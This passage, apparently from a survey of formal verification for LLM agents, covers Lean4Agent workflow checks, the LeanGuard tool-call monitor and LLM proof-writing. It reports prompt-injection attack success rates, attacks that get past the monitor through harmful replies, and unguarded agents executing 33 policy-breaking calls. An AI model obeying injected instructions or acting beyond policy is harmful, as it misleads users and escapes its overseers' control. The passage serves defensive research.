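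Rashie identifies the translation as the main weakness. If Aristotle maps a forbidden action to the symbol for a permitted one, Lean will approve it. Storing the rules as axioms is also dangerous, because two contradictory axioms would make every trade provable, and Lean does not check axioms for consistency. Rashie calls a trade without a proof "refuted", but the search may have failed to find a proof for a permitted trade.

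The paper describes a plan for deployment but reports no measurements of its own. Its speed figure of 5 microseconds comes from Cedar, Amazon's access-control language, where it is the average time to evaluate an access request with a model written in Lean. That is a different task from finding and checking a new proof for each trade.

### Lean4Agent: checking a plan before it runs

The designs discussed so far check single actions. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check an LLM agent's whole workflow, a graph of steps, each with an English instruction. Its library has three layers.

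The first layer checks the graph's structure. It can find a step that nothing leads to, or a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written. In one example, four searches run in parallel, but the workflow has no step that collects their results, so the next step cannot read them.

The second layer gives each step preconditions and postconditions, which consist of predicates such as "this variable is valid JSON with these fields". An LLM writes the predicates from the instructions. The library then checks that earlier steps establish each later step's preconditions. In one faulty workflow, a step produced "snippets" with a text and a source, while the next step required "passages" with a quotation and a page number.

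Other predicates concern the flow of information or the workflow as a whole. For example, a workflow for multiple-choice questions should judge each answer independently, so a step that judges answer B should not see the judgment on answer A. Of 40 workflows for questions about AI papers, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed after the researchers removed the predicates about the whole workflow.

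The third layer examines a recorded run to find the step that went wrong. It uses Lean or Python to evaluate the predicates that a program can check and an LLM judge for the rest, which made up 158 of the 1,460 predicates in the evaluated workflows. A companion method, LeanEvolve, passes the diagnosis to an LLM that rewrites the workflow.

For the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 generated candidate workflows. For each of two benchmarks, the researchers randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it. They ran the workflows on 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, and on 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench, which tests understanding of AI papers. The table gives the average success rates.

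| Model | SWE-Bench, passing | SWE-Bench, failing | ELAIP-Bench, passing | ELAIP-Bench, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.67% | 50.00% | 32.00% | 20.33% |
| GLM-5 | 58.00% | 50.67% | 37.33% | 25.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.33% | 46.00% | 36.00% | 28.33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.00% | 32.67% | 35.67% | 27.33% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.33% | 38.00% | 42.00% | 36.67% |
| Average | 58.27% | 43.47% | 36.60% | 27.53% |

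The gaps are 14.80 percentage points on SWE-Bench and 9.07 on ELAIP-Bench, which average to the paper's headline figure of 11.94. LeanEvolve then solved another 7.47% of the SWE-Bench problems on average.

### What the LLMExec assumption guarantees

Before any run exists, the second layer has to assume something about what the LLM does at each step. Wang and colleagues call their assumption LLMExec and describe it as local correctness of the LLM. With shortened names, the Lean version is:

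```lean
axiom llmExec (node : Node) (env : Env) (pre : node.precond env) :
  ∃ env', node.postcond env env'
```

Under the axiom, if the precondition holds, then some environment env′ satisfies the postcondition. The axiom does not mention an LLM. For the step "fix the bug", with the postcondition that all tests pass, this instance of the axiom is true if some patch passes the tests, even if no LLM ever finds that patch. Similarly, in CTL, EF φ can be true when AF φ is false, because a good outcome may be possible without being certain.

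The frame problem also recurs here, because the default postcondition constrains only the variables it lists and ignores the old environment. The axiom therefore does not guarantee that facts from earlier steps are still true in env′, but in the paper's example the checker carries facts forward from all earlier steps.

More seriously, the printed axiom is inconsistent. It applies to every definable node, and a node's author may replace the default postcondition. If a node has no preconditions and its postcondition is False, the axiom yields an environment for which False holds, and from False Lean can prove any statement, including 80 ≤ 50. Nothing in the paper suggests that a tested workflow had such a node. But a proof that relies on this axiom is not, by itself, evidence that its conclusion is true, even if Lean accepts it.

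An audit can expose such an axiom. Koomullil accepts a certificate only if Lean's command for listing axioms shows no axioms except three standard ones and any the author has declared. The list would show that a proof depends on llmExec, but a person would still have to notice the contradiction.

A better assumption would use a relation Output(node, env, env′), which is true if the LLM might turn env into env′ at that node. For each node in the workflow, the theorem would have the hypothesis

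∀ env ∀ env′ (precond(env) ∧ Output(node, env, env′) → postcond(env, env′))

This hypothesis is about how the LLM actually behaves. It can be false without making the logic inconsistent, and for a real LLM it often will be. The third layer in effect tests it on one run at a time.

### What the gap between passing and failing workflows shows

Workflows that passed the check failed, on average, on about 42% of the SWE-Bench problems and 63% of the ELAIP-Bench questions, so passing does not guarantee success. The check can probably pick out better workflows, which is what the experiment tests, but the sample is small.

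Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.00 to 19.60 points for the SWE-Bench gap. But each benchmark had only three passing and three failing workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow can change a group's average considerably. Even a result in which all three passing workflows beat all three failing ones would occur by chance one time in twenty. The five models all ran the same workflows, so their results are not independent. In a further test with six workflows from GPT-5.4, the passing ones also scored higher, by 40.67% to 29.00%.

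Passing workflows could also do better because they are more carefully written overall. The repair tests address this. In one failing SWE-Bench workflow, each step lacked access to the earlier conversation. After this was fixed, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. A repaired ELAIP-Bench workflow went from 22% to 43% with GLM-5. These results are better evidence that the defects themselves cause failures, but they come from only two workflows.

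GPT-5.5, used as an LLM judge, scored the three passing SWE-Bench workflows 2, 0 and 8, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8, so its scores would have been a poor guide. Explicit predicates helped here, but an ordinary program could use the same predicates to detect a missing field or a lost conversation, so the experiment does not show that they had to be in Lean.

The LeanEvolve figure of 7.47% mixes several effects, because the agent retried problems it had failed, with feedback from the tests, and some second attempts would have succeeded anyway. The ELAIP-Bench comparison separates these effects better, because both methods retried questions that the agent had first got wrong. Revision guided by the predicates solved about 7 percentage points more of these questions than revision by an LLM alone, on a subset of 20.

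### Are dependent types more expressive?

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train LLM agents with rewards based on the same kind of predicates. LLMs still annotate the workflows and sometimes make mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue in an appendix that dependent types are more expressive than LTL and the languages of SMT solvers, which are automatic provers for formulas about numbers, lists and other data.

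Several of the appendix's points about LTL are correct. Propositional LTL cannot describe nested data of unlimited depth or compare arbitrary values at different moments. However, the appendix does not consider the first-order temporal languages of Agent-C and AgentLTL, which can compare values.

The appendix's main example is wrong as it stands, because LTL can express "every edit is matched by a later test run". The formula is G (edit → F test), which has the same form as property D. If every edit needs its own test, the property involves unlimited counting, and LTL cannot express it for the same reason it cannot express E. The run "edit, edit, test" satisfies the formula but violates this stricter reading.

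SMT solvers generally cannot prove properties of recursive definitions, because such proofs need induction. This limitation affects finding proofs more than expressing properties. A person can supply the induction and leave each case to a solver. For property B, the remaining cases are simple arithmetic. Proofs in Lean also need a suitable induction, and for property E someone still has to find the stronger equation.

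The appendix then lists inductive types, proofs by induction, and quantification over predicates and workflows as advantages of dependent types. Higher-order logic has all of these too. In HOL, histories are an inductive type, recursive functions count the refunds for E, and F quantifies over all programs. Temporal logics can also be defined in HOL, although the appendix lists this as another advantage of Lean. These features distinguish both systems from LTL and SMT languages, but they are no reason to choose Lean over Isabelle/HOL.

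Dependent types allow an invariant to be part of a type that mentions particular values, as in Refund price h. HOL can state the same conditions as a predicate, but its type checker cannot enforce them because HOL types cannot depend on a history h. In dependent type theory, programs and proofs also share one language, and a function such as "check" can return data together with evidence about it.

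The last addition is universes, which are types whose values are themselves types. In Lean, Nat has type Type, Type has type Type 1, and so on, because a type of all types that included itself would lead to a paradox. With universes, a function can take a list of agents whose internal states have different types. HOL allows type variables in theorems but cannot quantify over types inside a formula, so the states would have to be encoded in one common type. HOL also has no variables for functions from types to types. The general definition of interaction trees needs such a variable to represent the possible events and the type of answer to each, so Isabelle/HOL cannot define these trees in the same general form, although it has coinductive datatypes. Universes also make Lean's logic stronger, which matters for agents that reason about one another.

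Dependent types can also make extra work for the programmer. The lists h and h ++ [], where ++ joins two lists, are provably equal, but Lean cannot establish this by computation alone. If a function takes a Refund price h, Lean therefore rejects a Refund price (h ++ []) until the programmer converts it with a proof that the two lists are equal. In HOL the refund's type would not depend on the history, so no conversion would be needed.

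## Placing one logic inside another

Nobody has to choose between the convenience of LTL and the strength of Lean or HOL. A strong logic can define a weaker one, prove that a decision procedure for it is correct, and then run that procedure. Villadsen, From and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Theorem Proving for Logic and Information*, give a small example in Isabelle/HOL, where the weaker logic is propositional. Their formulas are a datatype, as in any deep embedding, and consist of basic sentences and their negations joined by "and" and "or". The prover takes a list of formulas and tests whether at least one of them is true in every case:

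- It replaces "φ or ψ" with the two entries φ and ψ.
- For "φ and ψ", it solves two problems, one with φ in the list and one with ψ.
- When only basic sentences and their negations are left, it answers "true" if the list contains some sentence together with its negation.

Isabelle checks proofs that this function always stops and that it returns "true" exactly when the formula holds under every interpretation. Isabelle can then run the function, which returns "true" for "confirmed or not confirmed" and "false" for "confirmed and not confirmed".

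### What an embedding must preserve

An embedding translates each formula φ of the weaker logic into a formula T(φ) of the stronger one. It is faithful if φ is valid exactly when T(φ) is. An unfaithful embedding translates some valid formula into an invalid one, or some invalid formula into a valid one. For example, formulas about finite runs can be translated into ordinary LTL by repeating the last state of each run forever. The formula G X true ("there is always a next moment") then becomes valid, although it is false of every finite run.

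Vin, Miller and Fremont (2025) avoid this error in *LeanLTL* by giving each run a finite or infinite length. Their Lean library represents a temporal formula as the set of runs that satisfy it. They prove in Lean that for every LTL formula φ and every run t, t satisfies φ if and only if t satisfies T(φ), and they prove a corresponding theorem for LTLf. These theorems are stronger than agreement about validity because they show that a formula and its translation agree on each run.

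An embedding can also be faithful to one semantics of a logic and not to another. In *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) embed a logic that quantifies over objects and sets of objects. In their lightest embedding, a formula is a truth value of HOL. They prove that this embedding matches the general reading of "every set", which lets models leave some sets out, and not the standard reading. "Every set of orders has a complement" is valid on the standard reading but not in this embedding, so a user who assumed the standard reading would miss theorems.

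LeanLTL formulas can contain any Lean expression, including arithmetic and quantifiers over orders, so a single formula can express property B for any number of orders. LeanLTL lacks past operators such as "once", which are the natural way to write property C.

### Property C as a rule for tool calls

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses past-time operators in LeanLTL by reversing time. The paper's system, LeanGuard, checks each tool call that an LLM agent proposes against a policy written in Lean. It stores the history with the newest event first and treats it as a finite run, so each step forward along the run is a step into the past. "Once" then becomes LeanLTL's "eventually", "previous" becomes "next", and "since" becomes "until". The rules can also restrict an operator to a time window or to events about one customer or order. LeanGuard defines these restrictions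 in Lean too, but they go beyond LTLf.

In simplified notation, the shop's rule has two requirements, a temporal one for property C and a state predicate for the price:

```
refund(o,x) requires  ONCE confirm(o,x)
refund(o,x) requires  refunded(o) + x ≤ price(o)
```

Let price(o1) be 50, and let the history be request(o1), confirm(o1,40), refund(o1,40). The agent now proposes to pay 40 again. LeanGuard evaluates the first requirement on a run of four states:

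| Remaining history, newest first | Is the newest event confirm(o1,40)? |
|---|---|
| refund, confirm, request | No |
| confirm, request | Yes |
| request | No |
| empty | No |

"Eventually" needs only one "yes", so the requirement for C is met. The second requirement fails because 40 + 40 is more than 50, so LeanGuard denies the call. If the agent had proposed 10 dollars instead, the total would have been within the limit, but no state would have confirm(o1,10) as its newest event, so C would have blocked the payment.

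A stricter rule could require "¬refund(o,x) SINCE confirm(o,x)", meaning that the agent has not refunded this amount on this order since the customer last confirmed it. In the example, the latest event is a refund, so this rule also denies the second payment. The rule also implies property E, because any two equal refunds on an order must have a confirmation between them. E is more permissive. If the customer confirms 20 dollars twice in a row, E allows two refunds of 20 dollars, but the stricter rule allows only one until the customer confirms again.

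### The admission decision and its guarantee

A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. Let c be the context of a decision, which consists of the proposed call, the observed facts and the history. If P, R and F are the sets of permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, then

allow(c) ≡ (∃p∈P p(c)) ∧ (∀r∈R r(c)) ∧ (∀f∈F ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The last condition matters when data are missing. Suppose a policy forbids a refund if it would bring the total above the price, and the database has no price for the order. If the program treated the failed comparison as false, the policy would not apply and the refund could go through. LeanGuard instead records an error and denies the call.

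Sankar and colleagues prove that the rule evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the rules as defined in LeanLTL, and they extend the proof to the whole admission decision. Lean checks these proofs when it builds the policy, so no call waits for a proof. A script also rejects any of the system's theorems that depend on an unfinished proof or a nonstandard axiom, so it would exclude an assumption like Lean4Agent's LLMExec.

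The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the observations match the real state of the environment and every tool call with consequences passes through the monitor. The theorem does not establish property B, which requires a further proof that the policy implies B. The proof of property F supplies this for the two requirements above.

LeanGuard records a call before sending it. If the payment service times out, the record remains, so the agent cannot reuse a single-use permission while the outcome is unknown. The record does not help if the payment software repeats the request, as in the earlier example, because the repeat never reaches the monitor.

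### What LeanGuard blocked and what it cost

The evaluation used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On τ²-bench, each model attempted 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks without a guard, with a guard that only denied calls, and with a guard that also reported which rule had failed. An LLM-based tool drafted the policies, which had 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, and people corrected them. The other benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions directly or hides them in data it reads.

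| Benchmark and measure | No guard | LeanGuard with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench, episodes flagged by an LLM judge | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap, harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap, direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap, indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

Without a guard, the agents on τ²-bench executed at least 33 calls that changed data and broke the Lean policy. The number may be higher, because replaying the logs cannot show whether the customer had consented. With LeanGuard the number was zero, which follows from its design. The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, so the guard prevented a fairly rare kind of error on these tasks.

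The drop in completed tasks from 72.7% to 70.9% is not statistically significant, but success in retail fell by 7.9 percentage points while it rose slightly in the other two domains. With bare denials, overall success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. Part of the retail loss may come from a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls.

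The DTap results are weaker evidence of how well LeanGuard tells good calls from bad ones, because the agent had permission to read data but not to change it. LeanGuard therefore stopped harmless bookings and trades along with the attacks. In travel, finance and legal tasks, the success rates of direct attacks and harmless tasks both fell to zero. About half of the harmless tasks that agents solved only without the guard were medical ones in which LeanGuard had stopped them from registering the patient. The telecom results are more informative because harmless telecom tasks rarely require changing data. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while that of harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

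### Errors that the monitor does not catch

The LLM judge still flagged 88 τ²-bench episodes in which LeanGuard had explained its denials and admitted every executed call. Sankar and colleagues audited them and found three causes:

- The judge overlooked facts that LeanGuard had used. For example, it objected to 18 activations of roaming that were allowed because the simulator had reported the phone line as being abroad.
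- The benchmark had requirements that the Lean policy left out, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early.
- The record of the customer's consent was wrong. In one kind of case, the recorded approval omitted the customer's limit on the payment.

The judge is also one of the five tested models and graded its own episodes, so its rates are only a rough measure. But the errors in consent records are real gaps. In Agent-C, the agent's own LLM reports that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard instead requires a confirmation from outside the agent, tied to the exact action and usable once. In the experiments, however, a separate LLM call stood in for the confirmation screen. That call could also misread a conversation, and no theorem about the policy covers this step.

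LeanGuard also does not check what the agent says. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite the guard, the agent changed no data through its tools, and in 158 of them LeanGuard allowed no tool calls. The harm was in the reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judged by the reply alone, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. A refund agent could satisfy B, C and E while telling a customer that the shop never gives refunds.

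### Repairing a denied call with a proof

Because the policy is a Lean program, Lean can also search for a call that the policy would accept. Suppose the customer has confirmed both 40 and 10 dollars on o1 and has already received the 40. If the agent proposes 40 again, changing the amount to 10 satisfies both requirements. Sankar and colleagues wrote a Lean tactic (a program that constructs proofs) that tries up to 32 such edits in order of preference. It returns the first edited call that it can prove the policy would accept.

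They tested it on the 1,613 calls the policy had denied on τ²-bench. Of these, 252 failed because of the values in the call, and the tactic repaired 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The remaining calls needed something else, such as the customer's approval or an earlier step, or should not have happened at all.

The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. That suggests the repairs were often sensible, but agents that correct themselves may simply be more capable. The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that the customer wants it. Checking that requires a separate condition that lists acceptable edits, and a person has to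 write that condition well.

### Strategy Logic in the situation calculus

The stronger logic does not have to be a proof assistant's. Xiong and Liu (2016), in *Strategy Representation and Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, add two things to the situation calculus: joint actions, in which all players act at once, and variables for strategies, which are functions from situations to actions. Their translation T takes a Strategy Logic formula, a strategy for each player and a situation s. Its main clauses are short:

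- For "next φ", apply every player's strategy in s and translate φ in the resulting situation.
- For "some strategy x", write ∃x.
- For the binding (agent,x), replace the agent's current strategy with x.

The earlier property ∃x ∀y (agent,x)(customer,y) G within becomes

∃x ∀y ∀s (S0 ≤₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ s → Within(s))

where S0 ≤₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ s means that s is an executable history in which the agent follows x and the customer follows y. Xiong and Liu also turn each finite game into a basic action theory. They prove that the game satisfies a Strategy Logic sentence if and only if the theory entails the translation.

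The extended calculus can express more than Strategy Logic. For example, it can express that the agent has two winning strategies that begin with different actions. Xiong and Liu construct two games that satisfy exactly the same Strategy Logic sentences, but only one of them satisfies such a statement. One theory can also describe infinitely many games. In Chomp, two players take turns eating cookies from a grid, and whoever eats the poisoned corner cookie loses. A single entailment covers the first player's winning strategy for square grids of every size, whereas a model checker needs a separate game for each size, with at least 2ᵐ states for an m × m grid.

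However, Xiong and Liu describe reasoning in the extended calculus as "highly undecidable". Even in Strategy Logic, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable, as *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (2017) notes, but model checking a finite game always terminates. Xiong and Liu recover guaranteed termination for bounded action theories that also limit how many actions are available at once. The refund agent's theory is not bounded, and it does not limit the available actions either, because a customer may confirm any amount at any time. The shop would have to limit the amounts and the number of orders open for confirmation.

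### Knowledge and announcements in Isabelle/HOL

Villadsen and colleagues also embed epistemic logic, in which K φ means that an agent knows φ. Knowledge here is defined in terms of possible worlds, as in the situation calculus. They prove in Isabelle/HOL that a small set of axioms and rules is sound and complete for this logic.

Public announcement logic adds formulas [r]φ, meaning "if r is true, then φ holds after everyone hears r". Suppose the refund agent doesn't know whether the earlier total on o1 was 10 or 20, and let t be "the total was 10". We want to prove [t]K t, that after a true announcement of t the agent knows t. The axioms let us remove the announcement step by step:

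1. [t]K t is equivalent to t → K([t]t).
2. [t]t is equivalent to t → t, so the formula becomes t → K(t → t).
3. Since t → t is a tautology, the rules give K(t → t), and the whole formula follows.

The same idea proves completeness. If a formula with announcements is valid, so is its version without them. Because epistemic logic is complete, the version without announcements has a proof, and the axioms show that it is equivalent to the original. *Public Announcement Logic* (From 2026) extends the result to proofs from any set of premises and to several stricter notions of knowledge, including one on which agents can know only true things. Each stricter notion needs a proof that announcements preserve the relevant condition on possible worlds.

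This completeness theorem does not provide a program for finding proofs. *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge* (2021) instead uses a shallow embedding, which lets Isabelle's automatic tools solve the wise men puzzle, a standard test of reasoning about what others know.

### Leaving the weaker logic's fragment

Embedding a decidable logic in another logic does not automatically provide its decision procedure. Spot's *Using ppLTLTT to work with pure-past LTL subformulas* describes a program, ppLTLTT, that builds automata from formulas that use only propositional past operators. The automaton for "a since b" has two states, so a monitor needs to store only one bit. An algorithm can also decide whether a set of rules written as such formulas is contradictory, but no algorithm can decide this in every case once the rules contain arbitrary Lean predicates. If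 a shop's requirements contradicted one another, LeanGuard would deny every refund, and its soundness theorem would still be true.

Proofs about all runs also take more work. In one of LeanLTL's examples, a number starts at 5 and is squared at each step, and the claim is that it never falls below 5. This example is outside propositional LTL. The user has to choose induction over time. LeanLTL's simplification rules then turn the temporal operators into ordinary statements about numbers, and a Lean tactic for nonlinear arithmetic finishes the proof. Vin and colleagues leave adding decision procedures for the simpler fragments to future work.

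The Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of proofs checked by Isabelle, contains Joshua Schneider and Dmitriy Traytel's verified monitoring algorithm for metric first-order temporal logic. It also contains a verified proof checker for the same logic. With such a checker, as with the one for linear programs, a fast unverified program can do the search, but the user still depends on that program to accept the formula and find an answer.

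## Finding the proofs: automation and tools

A verified checker can confirm a proof, but a person or another program has to find it. Given a finite model and an LTL formula, a model checker needs no human help and always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory. No program can do the same for every claim in HOL or dependent type theory. In practice, a person or a language model plans the proof and breaks it into small claims, and automatic provers settle as many of these as they can.

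### How an SMT solver settles one step

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a claim, a user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values make the negation true, the claim always holds.

Take the induction step for property B. Let p be the price of an order, r the total refunded on it before an event, and r′ the total afterwards. If a permitted event could break B, some values would satisfy

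r ≤ p ∧ ((r + x ≤ p ∧ r′ = r + x) ∨ r′ = r) ∧ r′ > p

The part before "∨" describes a refund of x on this order, and the part after it describes any other event. The solver works roughly as follows:

1. It treats each comparison as a basic sentence and chooses truth values that satisfy the "and" and "or" structure. Suppose it chooses the refund.
2. It passes the chosen comparisons to a procedure for arithmetic, which finds a contradiction, because r + x cannot be both at most p and greater than p.
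3. It rules out this combination and chooses again. The only other choice is r′ = r, which contradicts r ≤ p and r′ > p.
4. No choices are left, so it returns "unsat". Every permitted event preserves B.

If a choice had been consistent with the arithmetic, the solver would have returned "sat" and the values it found. It can also return "unknown", often because the formula contains quantifiers. To use a fact about every order, the solver substitutes particular orders into it. De Moura, who created Lean and the solver Z3, remarks in *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* (2026) that Z3 may make millions of such substitutions when the proof needs only a handful.

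### Sledgehammer and grind

Isabelle's Sledgehammer lets a user send a goal to several outside provers with one command. Tools of this kind, known as hammers, have three parts, which Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, in *lean SMT*, list:

1. A premise selector picks facts from the library that look relevant to the goal.
2. A translator turns the goal and these facts into the logic of the outside provers, which then search for a proof.
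3. If a prover succeeds, the hammer uses its result to rebuild the proof inside the proof assistant, whose core checks every step.

Barbosa and colleagues cite older results in which hammers proved 40% of the Mizar library of mathematics and 47% of Flyspeck, a large HOL Light project, with similar results in Isabelle.

The translation needs care because most outside provers use first-order logic. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) describes a similar tool for Lean that turns each function into an object and adds a symbol for applying it. The program p in property F then becomes an ordinary object, and p(h,e) becomes app(p,h,e). The tool represents a natural number as an integer with the condition that it is at least 0. Without this condition, the true statement "every amount is at least 0" would become a false statement about all integers, and a prover could derive anything from it. CoqHammer,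 a hammer for Rocq, leaves out some conditions on types but remains safe because Rocq checks the rebuilt proof.

Lean's grind tactic avoids the translation by working directly on Lean's own expressions. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a whiteboard that several reasoning procedures share. For property A it would work like this:

1. Assume the opposite of the goal, that the final total on o1 is not 40.
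2. Write the known facts on the board and group all terms known to be equal.
3. Find stored theorems that match terms on the board, and add the resulting facts. The definition of "total" adds that the refund raised the total by 40, that the confirmation and the request left it unchanged, and that it started at 0.
4. Run the arithmetic solvers. They find that the total is 40, which contradicts the assumption.

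If grind finds no contradiction, it splits the problem into cases and continues with each, so it is a poor choice for puzzles with millions of cases. For those, Lean has a separate tactic, bv_decide, which calls an outside solver for propositional logic and checks the certificate it returns.

He and colleagues compared five Lean tools on 754 verification conditions, the small claims that together establish that a program is correct. The tactic grind proved 641 of them (85.0%). Their own tool, crush, uses the SMT solver cvc5 and settled 709 (94.0%) when they trusted the solver's answers, or 693 (91.9%) when they required a complete Lean proof. On the claims in the largest test set that both tools could prove, grind took 26 milliseconds on average and crush took 461. An older tool, lean-smt, proved 431 of the 754. According to *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026), lean-smt has no special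 support for natural numbers, which would make it less suited to claims about refund amounts.

### What the tools can do with properties A to F

Software had already split whole programs into most of those 754 claims, so the comparison measures how well the tools finish a proof, not how well they plan one. For the refund agent, only property A needs no plan:

| Property | What a person or a language model adds | What the tools can then finish |
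|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The whole proof |
| B | Induction on the history | Every case |
| C | Induction on the history | Every case |
| D | A quantity that falls with each answer, and the assumption that the agent keeps answering | The check that each answer lowers the quantity |
| E | Induction, and the equation "refunds plus unused confirmations equal confirmations" | Every case |
| F | Induction, and the property to use for Q | Every case, with p as an arbitrary program |

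An SMT solver generally supplies none of the middle column. Sledgehammer does not usually find inductions either, but it can reuse earlier theorems. If the library already contains F, Sledgehammer could probably find a proof that B holds for a particular guarded program.

Lean has a command, "try?", that guesses an induction and runs grind on each case, so it might prove B and C without help. De Moura gives a larger example, a program that simplifies nested if-then-else expressions. One earlier proof of its correctness in Lean took about 300 lines. The new one is a single line that starts an induction and calls grind, and "try?" finds it automatically.

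### Why someone has to find the invariant

Property B is easy partly because the shop's rule mentions the total directly. Suppose a programmer instead stores left(o), the amount that the shop can still refund on o. It starts at price(o), each refund of x lowers it by x, and the program tests x ≤ left(o) before paying. B is still true, but the induction now fails. An SMT solver might return this state:

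- price(o) = 50
- refunded(o) = 50
- left(o) = 10

B holds here, yet the program would allow a payment of 10 dollars and bring the total to 60. No sequence of events leads to this state, so, as with property E, the induction needs a stronger invariant:

refunded(o) + left(o) = price(o)

Every event preserves this equation, and B follows because left(o) is never negative.

The solver's answer is only one bad state. If the programmer excludes it, the solver can return the same state with left(o) = 9, and so on. Someone has to notice what all these states have in common and express it as a formula. Automatic methods can sometimes do this, but no algorithm succeeds for every program, and Kelly and Pearce's method never stops on property E. Language models are useful because they can guess an invariant, which a solver or proof assistant can then test.

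### Language models as proof writers

Interactive proof used to require a lot of expert time. Jensen's proof about a GOAL agent with five actions, for example, took about 1,100 lines. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) measured how far language models have changed this, using 423 tasks from vericoding-benchmark. Each task gives a model a formal specification, and the model has to write a Lean program and prove it correct.

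The results depended heavily on how Yao ran the model. With reasoning turned off, no library search and five attempts, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in the benchmark's original evaluation. Yao then turned on reasoning, let the model search Lean's mathematical library and kept its earlier attempts in the conversation. It solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within fifty. The ten-call run cost about $65, or roughly 25 cents per solved task, excluding the price of rereading stored text.

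Models have also improved in Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes specifications and invariants and an SMT solver completes the proof. In the DafnyBench benchmark, the hints, including the invariants, are removed from 782 programs, and a model must restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. In 2024, when the benchmark appeared, the best model solved about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later test in which the best single model solved about 89%. In *AxDafny* (June 2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues reached 92.7% with a system that uses the verifier's error messages to repair its answers. Models can therefore now find many of the invariants that people once had to supply.

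Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 multi-file Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification.

| Test | Language | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | Dafny | 92.7% | June 2026 |
| Yao's selection from vericoding-benchmark, 423 tasks | Lean | 95.0% | May 2026 |
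| Vero, 43 projects | Lean | 27 projects complete | August 2026 |

GPT-5.5 achieved the Vero result, and Claude Opus 4.8 came next with 8 projects. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Those it failed to prove typically came in groups that depended on the same few missing invariants. In the completed projects, auxiliary theorems that the agents devised made up about 73% of the lines of proof, and most of these projects reused such theorems across several specifications. Newer models probably complete more projects.

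None of these three tests accepts proofs in Isabelle or Rocq. Vero includes projects from Rocq, but Ye and colleagues translated them into Lean. The tests also provide little evidence about ordinary software. *AutoSpec* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks do not systematically use real programs translated automatically into the prover's language, and it fills this gap for Rust programs.

Mathematics shows how far the method can scale. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version existed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

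### The tools and what their users have to trust

The four foundations benefit unequally from this progress, because their software differs so much:

| Foundation | Main tools | Examples of use | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation calculus | Golog interpreters, CASLve | Mostly research prototypes | The interpreter, or PVS |
| Temporal logics | SPIN, NuSMV, Uppaal, MCMAS | Vehicle convoys, schedulers, network defence | The whole model checker |
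| Higher-order logic | Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, HOL Light | The seL4 operating-system kernel, the Archive of Formal Proofs | A small core |
| Dependent type theory | Lean, Rocq, Agda | Amazon's access-control language Cedar (Lean), the C compiler CompCert (Rocq) | A small core |

Lean has grown especially fast. By the project's own count in June, it had more than 250,000 installations through code editors, and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on it (Lean, 2026). Its mathematical library had over two million lines by 2025. SMT solvers also have an active community, which held its 21st competition in 2026 (*Blazing-Fast SMT-LIB Parsing for Rust and Lean*, 2026).

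The situation calculus is at the other extreme. Claßen and Liu write that no concrete implementations or benchmarks exist for its full expressiveness, even within decidable limits. Some recent planning programs work directly with first-order descriptions, but they assume a finite set of objects. For now, the most practical way to automate proofs about an unlimited number of orders is probably to encode the action theory in a proof assistant, as CASLve did in PVS, and use that assistant's tools.

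The size of a proof assistant's trusted core matters because only errors in the core can make a false theorem pass. HOL Light's core has about 400 lines of code and Lean's has several thousand, whereas a major SMT solver has hundreds of thousands. An SMT solver can produce a proof for a smaller program to check, but support for this is incomplete. In tests of crush, cvc5 failed to produce a usable proof for 431 of the 503 claims it had settled. Lean's own tactics then found proofs for most of those 431.

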